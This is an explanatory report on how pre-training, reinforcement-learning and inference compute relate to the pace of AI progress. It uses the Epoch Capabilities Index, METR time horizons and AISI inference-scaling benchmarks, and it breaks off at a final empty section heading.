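# Compute spending and the pace of AI progress: the role of inference and post-training compute

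## What compute is, where it is spent, and how AI progress is measured

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. Companies that buy and rent chips often count chip-hours instead. Developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, have multiplied their use of compute year after year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seventy times as much, to train GPT-4, released less than three years later in March 2023. Across notable models, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

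Since 2024, AI models have improved faster than before on several measures, and developers have changed where they spend compute. They used to spend most of it on one long first stage of training. Now they also spend heavily on a later stage, in which models practise on tasks, and on letting models reason at length when people use them. Whether the faster pace can continue depends partly on how much each kind of spending improves models and on how much more compute companies can get. A rival explanation for the faster pace is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. If so, the pace may depend less on spending.

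### Where a model uses compute

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two FLOP for every parameter in use, so a model using 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token, because the computer must also calculate how to change each parameter.

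Developers start spending on compute well before they train the final model. Researchers train many small trial models to compare data, designs and settings, and they drop most of the ideas they test. The compute used for this work is called research compute, and it now includes compute used by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to do part of the research. A developer pays for research compute whether or not a product follows, though what the researchers learn carries over to later models.

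Pre-training comes next. The model works through trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. All later training is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that does what people ask. Reinforcement learning (RL) now dominates post-training. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL therefore uses compute both to generate the attempts and to learn from them. A developer pays for pre-training and post-training once per model, however many people use it.

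Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the compute a model uses when it runs. Every answer uses some, and the amount depends on how much the model writes. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained with RL to write long chains of thought. If the 100-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, it uses about fifty times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. Ten billion such answers would use as much compute as training GPT-4, and a service that gave 100 million of them a day would reach that total in about a hundred days.

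The effects of RL and longer reasoning are hard to separate in the historical record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists larger inference budgets, heavier use of RL and the first reasoning tokens as changes that came within the same few months. Published compute totals also differ in what they cover. For instance, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines training and experiments as "R&D compute" and leaves out inference.

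### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring. Each benchmark is useful only for comparing models within a narrow range of ability. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is no help in comparing GPT-2 with its predecessor, since both would score zero. Strong reasoning models would all get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so it would barely distinguish them.

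Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores climb on that particular benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, a model three units better 95%, and a model four units better 98%. The same one-unit gain is thus worth 23 percentage points in the middle of the range and three near the top, which makes raw scores a poor guide to the pace of progress.

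A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepness values that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Models with scores on different tests can be compared because the tests have some models in common. If models A and B have scores on an easy test, and B and C have scores on a hard one, then B connects A with C even though no test covers both.

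Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The unit is arbitrary, so a single score means nothing on its own, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope over time means faster progress.

How far to trust that "equally" is open to dispute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of each interval also comes from modelling assumptions. A single number also can't capture everything. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. In the scale's favour, the calculation uses neither dates nor compute, yet the estimated capabilities of the leading models rose in nearly a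 straight line over time. The method did not force that result, although replacing σ with a differently shaped curve could bend the line somewhat.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

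On the suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work by itself, as METR (2026) has warned. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

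Charts of the time horizon generally have a logarithmic vertical axis, so the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 to 8 hours. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis, they would stay near the bottom for years and then rise steeply. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which means the horizon grows to about 3.6 times its length each year. A steeper line would mean a shorter doubling time, and a line that bent upwards would mean that the doubling time was shrinking.

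Equal distances on such a chart need not be equally hard to cover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The paper does not challenge the exponential growth, since its estimates do not use release dates.

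The highest measurements are also very uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. As the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR called anything above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and put recent models at about a human working week, but the human times are again mostly estimates.

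For measuring the pace of progress, the slope of METR's time horizon trend matters more than its level, and the slope is less sensitive to errors in the estimates of human task times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR moved to its January task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

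The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds roughly to a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

### Equal steps from equal multiples

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers worked out "scaling laws" for pre-training. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then showed that, to make the best use of a given compute budget, developers should increase model size and training data in about equal proportion.

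Similarly, models' performance on tasks tends to rise by equal steps when compute is multiplied by equal factors, so going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. They plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute and got nearly straight lines over about four orders of magnitude. After they allowed for each line's starting level, a single slope for all the lines explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models with a poor balance of size and data. The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The lines also flatten a little at the top, which would mean that multiplying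 compute improves performance somewhat less at the highest levels.

In a hypothetical case where every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to some index, a developer that keeps multiplying its compute by ten at regular intervals would gain points at a steady pace, while one whose compute growth slows would gain them more and more slowly.

| Year | Compute, steady growth | Index | Compute, slowing growth | Index |
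|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 50 | 117 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 100 | 120 |

The steady developer gains ten points every year, but it has to add 9 units of compute in the first year, 90 in the second and 900 in the third. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing compute. Progress can also slow while spending reaches record levels. The other developer adds more compute each year than the year before (9 units, then 40, then 50), but its yearly gain drops from ten points to seven and then to three because its total compute grows tenfold, then fivefold, then only twofold.

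### Dollars, compute and better methods

The example leaves out improvements in methods and in how much compute a dollar buys. Discussions of AI spending often confuse three quantities: the dollars a company spends; the compute it gets, which is dollars times FLOP per dollar; and what Whitfill and colleagues call effective compute, which is compute times a multiplier for algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that yield the same capability from less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, so a developer could match last year's model with less than a third of last year's compute.

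Suppose that in one year a company doubles its spending on training, FLOP per dollar rises 1.4-fold (another invented figure) and methods improve 3.5-fold. The company's compute grows 2.8-fold and its effective compute grows 9.8-fold. If the index in the table responds to effective compute, it rises by about ten points: three from the extra dollars, one and a half from cheaper computation and nearly five and a half from better methods. If the company then holds its spending flat, effective compute still grows 4.9-fold a year and the index gains almost seven points.

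That last figure assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate on a fixed budget. Researchers need compute to find better methods, so the 3.5 might shrink too. The real shares are also much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale, a bigger share than compute has in this example. Converting dollars to compute is also imprecise. To convert OpenAI's spending into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how much of the time they were in use.

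## How much faster AI has improved since 2024

Epoch AI now estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best models without long reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every three to four months counting only from 2024. Both measures suggest that progress became roughly twice as fast, though the exact factor and the date of the change are harder to determine.

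### The first sign of a break

Epoch AI first found the speed-up in data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared how well a single straight line and two straight lines joined at a breakpoint fit the 17 record-setting scores. It tested 5,000 dates for the breakpoint to find the one that gave the smallest errors.

The best date for the hinge was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. A hinged line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust, so the analysts used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. One favoured the hinged line by a factor of 13.5 and the other by 5.7. When they redrew the 17 scores at random 2,000 times, leaving some out and repeating others, the hinged line was still preferred in 80% to 90% of the draws.

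That is decent evidence of a speed-up, but its size is very uncertain. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 for the factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Some early scores are also rough. For example, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, could score anywhere from 104 to 122. The analysts also did not check whether a smooth curve would fit the record as well as a hinge does.

### Eight curves and four measures

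The shape of the trend affects forecasts. If progress shifted to a steeper straight line, each ten-point gain on the index will keep taking about the same time, but if progress is still accelerating, each gain will take less time than the last.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore compared eight shapes. They included a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that steepen continuously, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which shoots off to infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted all eight to four measures:

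- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which they built from several benchmarks in much the same way as the ECI
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

The analysts judged the curves on scores they had held back, because a flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this through the rest of the data, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. They ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a period long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to allow many tests within a few years of data.

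Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The analysts still found a speed-up when they prepared the data in four different ways. One of these corrected for how often companies release models, because more frequent releases can make progress seem faster even when it is not.

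The separate lines had an advantage because only they used the analysts' labels of each model as reasoning or non-reasoning. Several of the steepening curves also did well on any one measure. The study is therefore much better evidence that progress sped up than that it has settled into a new constant pace.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. A real speed-up could also easily go unnoticed because there is little data. The benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, and the first cut-off was in January 2025, months after those models had appeared.

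### Fourteen points a year

The later update uses ECI data from 1 September 2026. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slope was 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models and 14 for the reasoning models.

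On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The reasoning line's steeper slope has since added more to the gap than the initial jump did. If the non-reasoning line had continued, it would have reached Claude Fable 5's score of 162 in the spring of 2029, almost three years later than the model did.

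The reasoning line shows no obvious further bend. No model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, so the record was nearly three points below the line. That was still just inside the range Epoch AI expected for the next record.

Other indexes can show a different rate of progress for the same models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, discussed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the ECI, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks. He also warned that this was only one model and that an unusually large training run might explain the jump. METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about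 twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three overlapping periods, on both the original tasks and the larger set that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks | Growth per year, January 2026 tasks |
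|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row also includes the recent models, so it does not isolate the earlier trend. METR reused the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than rerunning those models on the new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

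Other analyses of the data show a smaller change. When Epoch AI fitted its hinged line to METR's original results, it found a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. He had thought that a large expansion of RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. Instead, he saw progress perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

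Part of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. On the January set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend between them steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The human completion times may also be biased. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time.

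The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found is another reason for caution. From GPT-4's release until about the end of 2024, the leading models' horizons lay in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of the rapid growth during 2024 may have been easier to achieve. The flat stretch cannot explain all of the rapid growth, because growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days.

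From early 2026 the January tasks were too easy to measure models' horizons precisely, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though she did not take the number literally.

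Todd says the longest task in the set would take a person about 30 hours. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The 89-day figure predates these models, and later measurements on the same tasks are too imprecise to show whether the pace has changed again. In its November 2026 update, which used longer tasks, METR found that the exponential trend was continuing on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

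### Progress that a computer can check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, which developers have worked especially hard on. Tasks in these areas can be scored automatically, which makes them easy to use for both benchmarks and RL. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* raises the same concern about METR's coding tasks but says the similar change in the ECI is somewhat reassuring. This check is weaker than it appears. Epoch AI counts the ECI among the measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, so the two measures could agree because they share a bias.

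For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports some progress on test design, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart cannot show whether progress sped up in 2024, and a METR researcher expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

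Performance on real work is also well below what one would expect from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A model can be worse at messy work and still improve at the same rate, so a constant gap would be little evidence about the pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the pattern lasts, the speed-up on benchmarks will overstate the speed-up in useful work.

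METR has also found exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels, so progress is probably not confined to software. But steady exponential growth in a field is not evidence of acceleration there.

### When the speed-up began

In Epoch AI's first analysis, the speed-up begins in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models appeared. Even the latest date in the analysis's 90% range is a few weeks before they appeared, which looks odd if reasoning models caused the speed-up.

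Some of the mismatch comes from fitting two lines that must meet, which rules out a sudden jump. If scores did jump in September 2024, the fitted line has to start rising faster before then to reach the higher scores. The two separate lines in the Epoch AI update show how large this effect can be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The dating of one model may also have contributed. The first analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132 and a date in May 2024, but in the later data the May version scores 127 and the September version almost 133.

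But non-reasoning models also improved faster from the spring of 2024. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year is thus an average of a very slow period and a fast one of about 11 points a year, which is not far below the reasoning models' 14. The two slopes are rough because there are few models and their scores are uncertain (GPT-4's could be anywhere from 121 to 130). Still, they suggest that something other than long reasoning was already helping, possibly larger models, better data, or RL applied to models that answer at once.

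Heavier RL, reasoning tokens and larger inference budgets arrived together in reasoning models, so the trend lines measure their combined effect. Finding out how much each contributed would take experiments that vary one at a time, such as running the same trained model with different limits on how much it can reason.

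## How more compute at the time of use improves results

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of the trained model's accuracy with different amounts of inference compute on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the chart that accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% as compute increased a hundredfold. The points lie close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points. OpenAI did not change the model's parameters between runs, so the gain came from the extra compute alone.

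Ord found much the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. On some other benchmarks, scores level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

o1 spent its extra compute on a longer chain of thought. A developer can also have a model try the same problem many times, let it work for hours with tools, or set several models to work on one job. The returns run out for different reasons in each case.

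### Longer chains of thought

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, and some problems need more steps than that allows. A chain of thought lets the model store intermediate results. To multiply two six-digit numbers, for instance, it can write down the partial products and then add them up. It can also detect a mistake and try another method.

A longer chain of reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and a model that has settled on a wrong answer may just repeat the same steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where longer runs made results worse. In their own tests, the researchers allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call to the model, reportedly the point where accuracy peaks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

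*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots scores on several benchmarks against the number of tokens used. Using more tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year period, and in most periods the runs with the most tokens did not get the best scores. However, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has generally grown, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning.

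More inference can also make up for less training, up to a point. In the same data, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match a score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, that models with ten times the training compute reached with about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2. Once the score of the model with less training stops rising, more tokens will not help it catch up.

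### Many attempts and a way to choose among them

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which comes to 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The compute bill grows in proportion to k. Across a whole benchmark, the first few attempts deal with the easy problems, and each further multiple of compute reaches a harder group. The online text *Test-Time Compute Scaling* describes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer grew in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The pattern held over four orders of magnitude.

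Generating many candidate answers helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Developers can run tests on a program, and proof checkers can verify a formal proof. Where no such check exists, one option is a majority vote among the candidates. But if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Another option is to have a second model grade the candidates, but its mistakes then limit how much the results can improve.

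### Long trajectories and teams of agents

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. The model uses compute to read results as well as to reason and write commands. This compute helps because the results contain information the model could not have worked out by reasoning alone, such as the line where a program crashed.

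Longer tasks also need more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rises with the time a skilled person would need, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore requires about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

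Running an agent for longer stops improving results when the agent loses track of what it has done or cannot determine whether it is making progress. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Past that limit, the agent has to rely on notes and summaries, and it may not be able to recover details they leave out.

Several agents can split a job between them, but they use extra tokens to divide the work, exchange messages and merge the results. The method suits jobs whose parts do not depend on one another, and each agent needs to keep only its own part in its context window. It also saves time, but if a quarter of the work has to happen in sequence, the job will take at least a quarter of the time one agent would need, however many agents share it.

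### Measured gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. All the models in the main experiment worked within the same simple agent program, and the researchers made three changes to the usual way of testing:

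- They raised the limit on tokens to between 5 million and 30 million per run, counting what the model read as well as what it wrote.
- They used context compaction. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written. This lets a run continue for millions of tokens even though the smallest context window among the models holds 200,000.
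- They let the model submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that the program had saved its answer.

The table gives average gains in percentage points. The first column of gains compares the larger token limit with the top of the range typical of published tests. The next compares a model's first submission with the best level it reached by resubmitting. The last shows the effect of dividing the total budget for one long run among ten separate runs. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added.

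| Benchmark | Token limit, typical → raised | Gain from raised limit | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
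| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Raising the limit produced only small gains on the two software benchmarks, partly because testers already allow many tokens there. When AISI started from a limit of 1 million tokens instead, raising it to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the questions depend on knowledge that more work does not supply, or because of how the benchmark is graded. The two large gains in the first column varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

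The last two columns call for more caution, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later abandoned that answer. A real user would have to know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. A small trial suggested that using a model as a judge could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

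Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used their whole token budget. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million.

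Dividing the budget among ten runs helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did better with one long run. The ten runs worked independently, so these results do not measure what cooperating agents could add.

### Beyond the lengths seen in training

During RL training, a model can reason about each task only up to some limit, and it may or may not be able to make good use of more reasoning later. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), written by James Tillman for the research group Forethought, distinguishes these two cases and uses the term "compute extrapolation" for when a model keeps improving with far more compute per task than it used in training.

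To say what counts as "more than in training", he sets a threshold N such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used at most N FLOP each. Using the single largest task instead would let one freak case set the threshold, even though the model could hardly have learned much from it. He then defines two quantities. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict:

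performance = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N)),

where x is the compute used on the task and f is the curve fitted to results below N. If p is 1, the old trend continues, and if p is 0, extra compute beyond N achieves nothing.

A hypothetical model has a threshold equivalent to 100,000 tokens of reasoning. It scores 60% at that length, and up to that point each tenfold increase in tokens has added 20 points, so the trend predicts 80% at a million tokens. If the model scores 70% there, it has made half the predicted gain, and p is 0.5. If it then reaches 73% at 2 million tokens and stops improving, its ceiling is 20, because 2 million is 20 times the threshold. At 10 million tokens, the trend predicts 100% but the model still scores 73%, so p falls to about a third.

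Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not extrapolate in this way. He believes developers began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. This is hard for outsiders to prove directly, because companies do not publish how much compute their models spent on each training task.

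The public test results fit his account. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 tried to break into simulated networks. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, and AISI saw no plateau. But when McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens on one of these networks, two levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview after completing most of the attack. Newer models may also have trained on longer tasks, in which case some of their improvement at larger budgets would not be extrapolation.

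Whether a model can extrapolate affects the pace of progress, because a model that cannot do so needs training on longer tasks before it can make use of longer runs. If it can, anyone willing to pay for a longer run can get results now that would otherwise have had to wait for a later model. Tillman expects this to work best in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. He also expects the ceiling and slope to rise as developers get better at managing context and coordinating agents.

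### Why one fixed budget can misstate the pace

If newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, the measured rate of progress depends on the budget that the tester chose. Suppose two models came out six months apart and had these time horizons:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Over six months, the horizon doubled once with the small budget and twice with the large one. A tester who gave the older model the small budget and the newer model the large one would see three doublings, but the older model could have achieved one of them by using more tokens.

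In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the estimated 80% time horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and those tasks distinguish the newest models from earlier ones.

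McFadyen and colleagues looked at what newer models do better. They found that later models solved more of the tasks on all six benchmarks they could analyse in this way, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. Later models also used fewer tokens on four of the six.

METR's time horizon should be less affected by tight budgets, because METR tries to run each model until its performance levels off. METR told Ord, who describes the method in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), that its headline figures are meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost. Even so, METR's chart for GPT-5 suggested that METR might have stopped that model too soon. AISI also warns that a very high limit can mean paying for tokens that add nothing, so no single budget suits every model.

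### Paying for every answer

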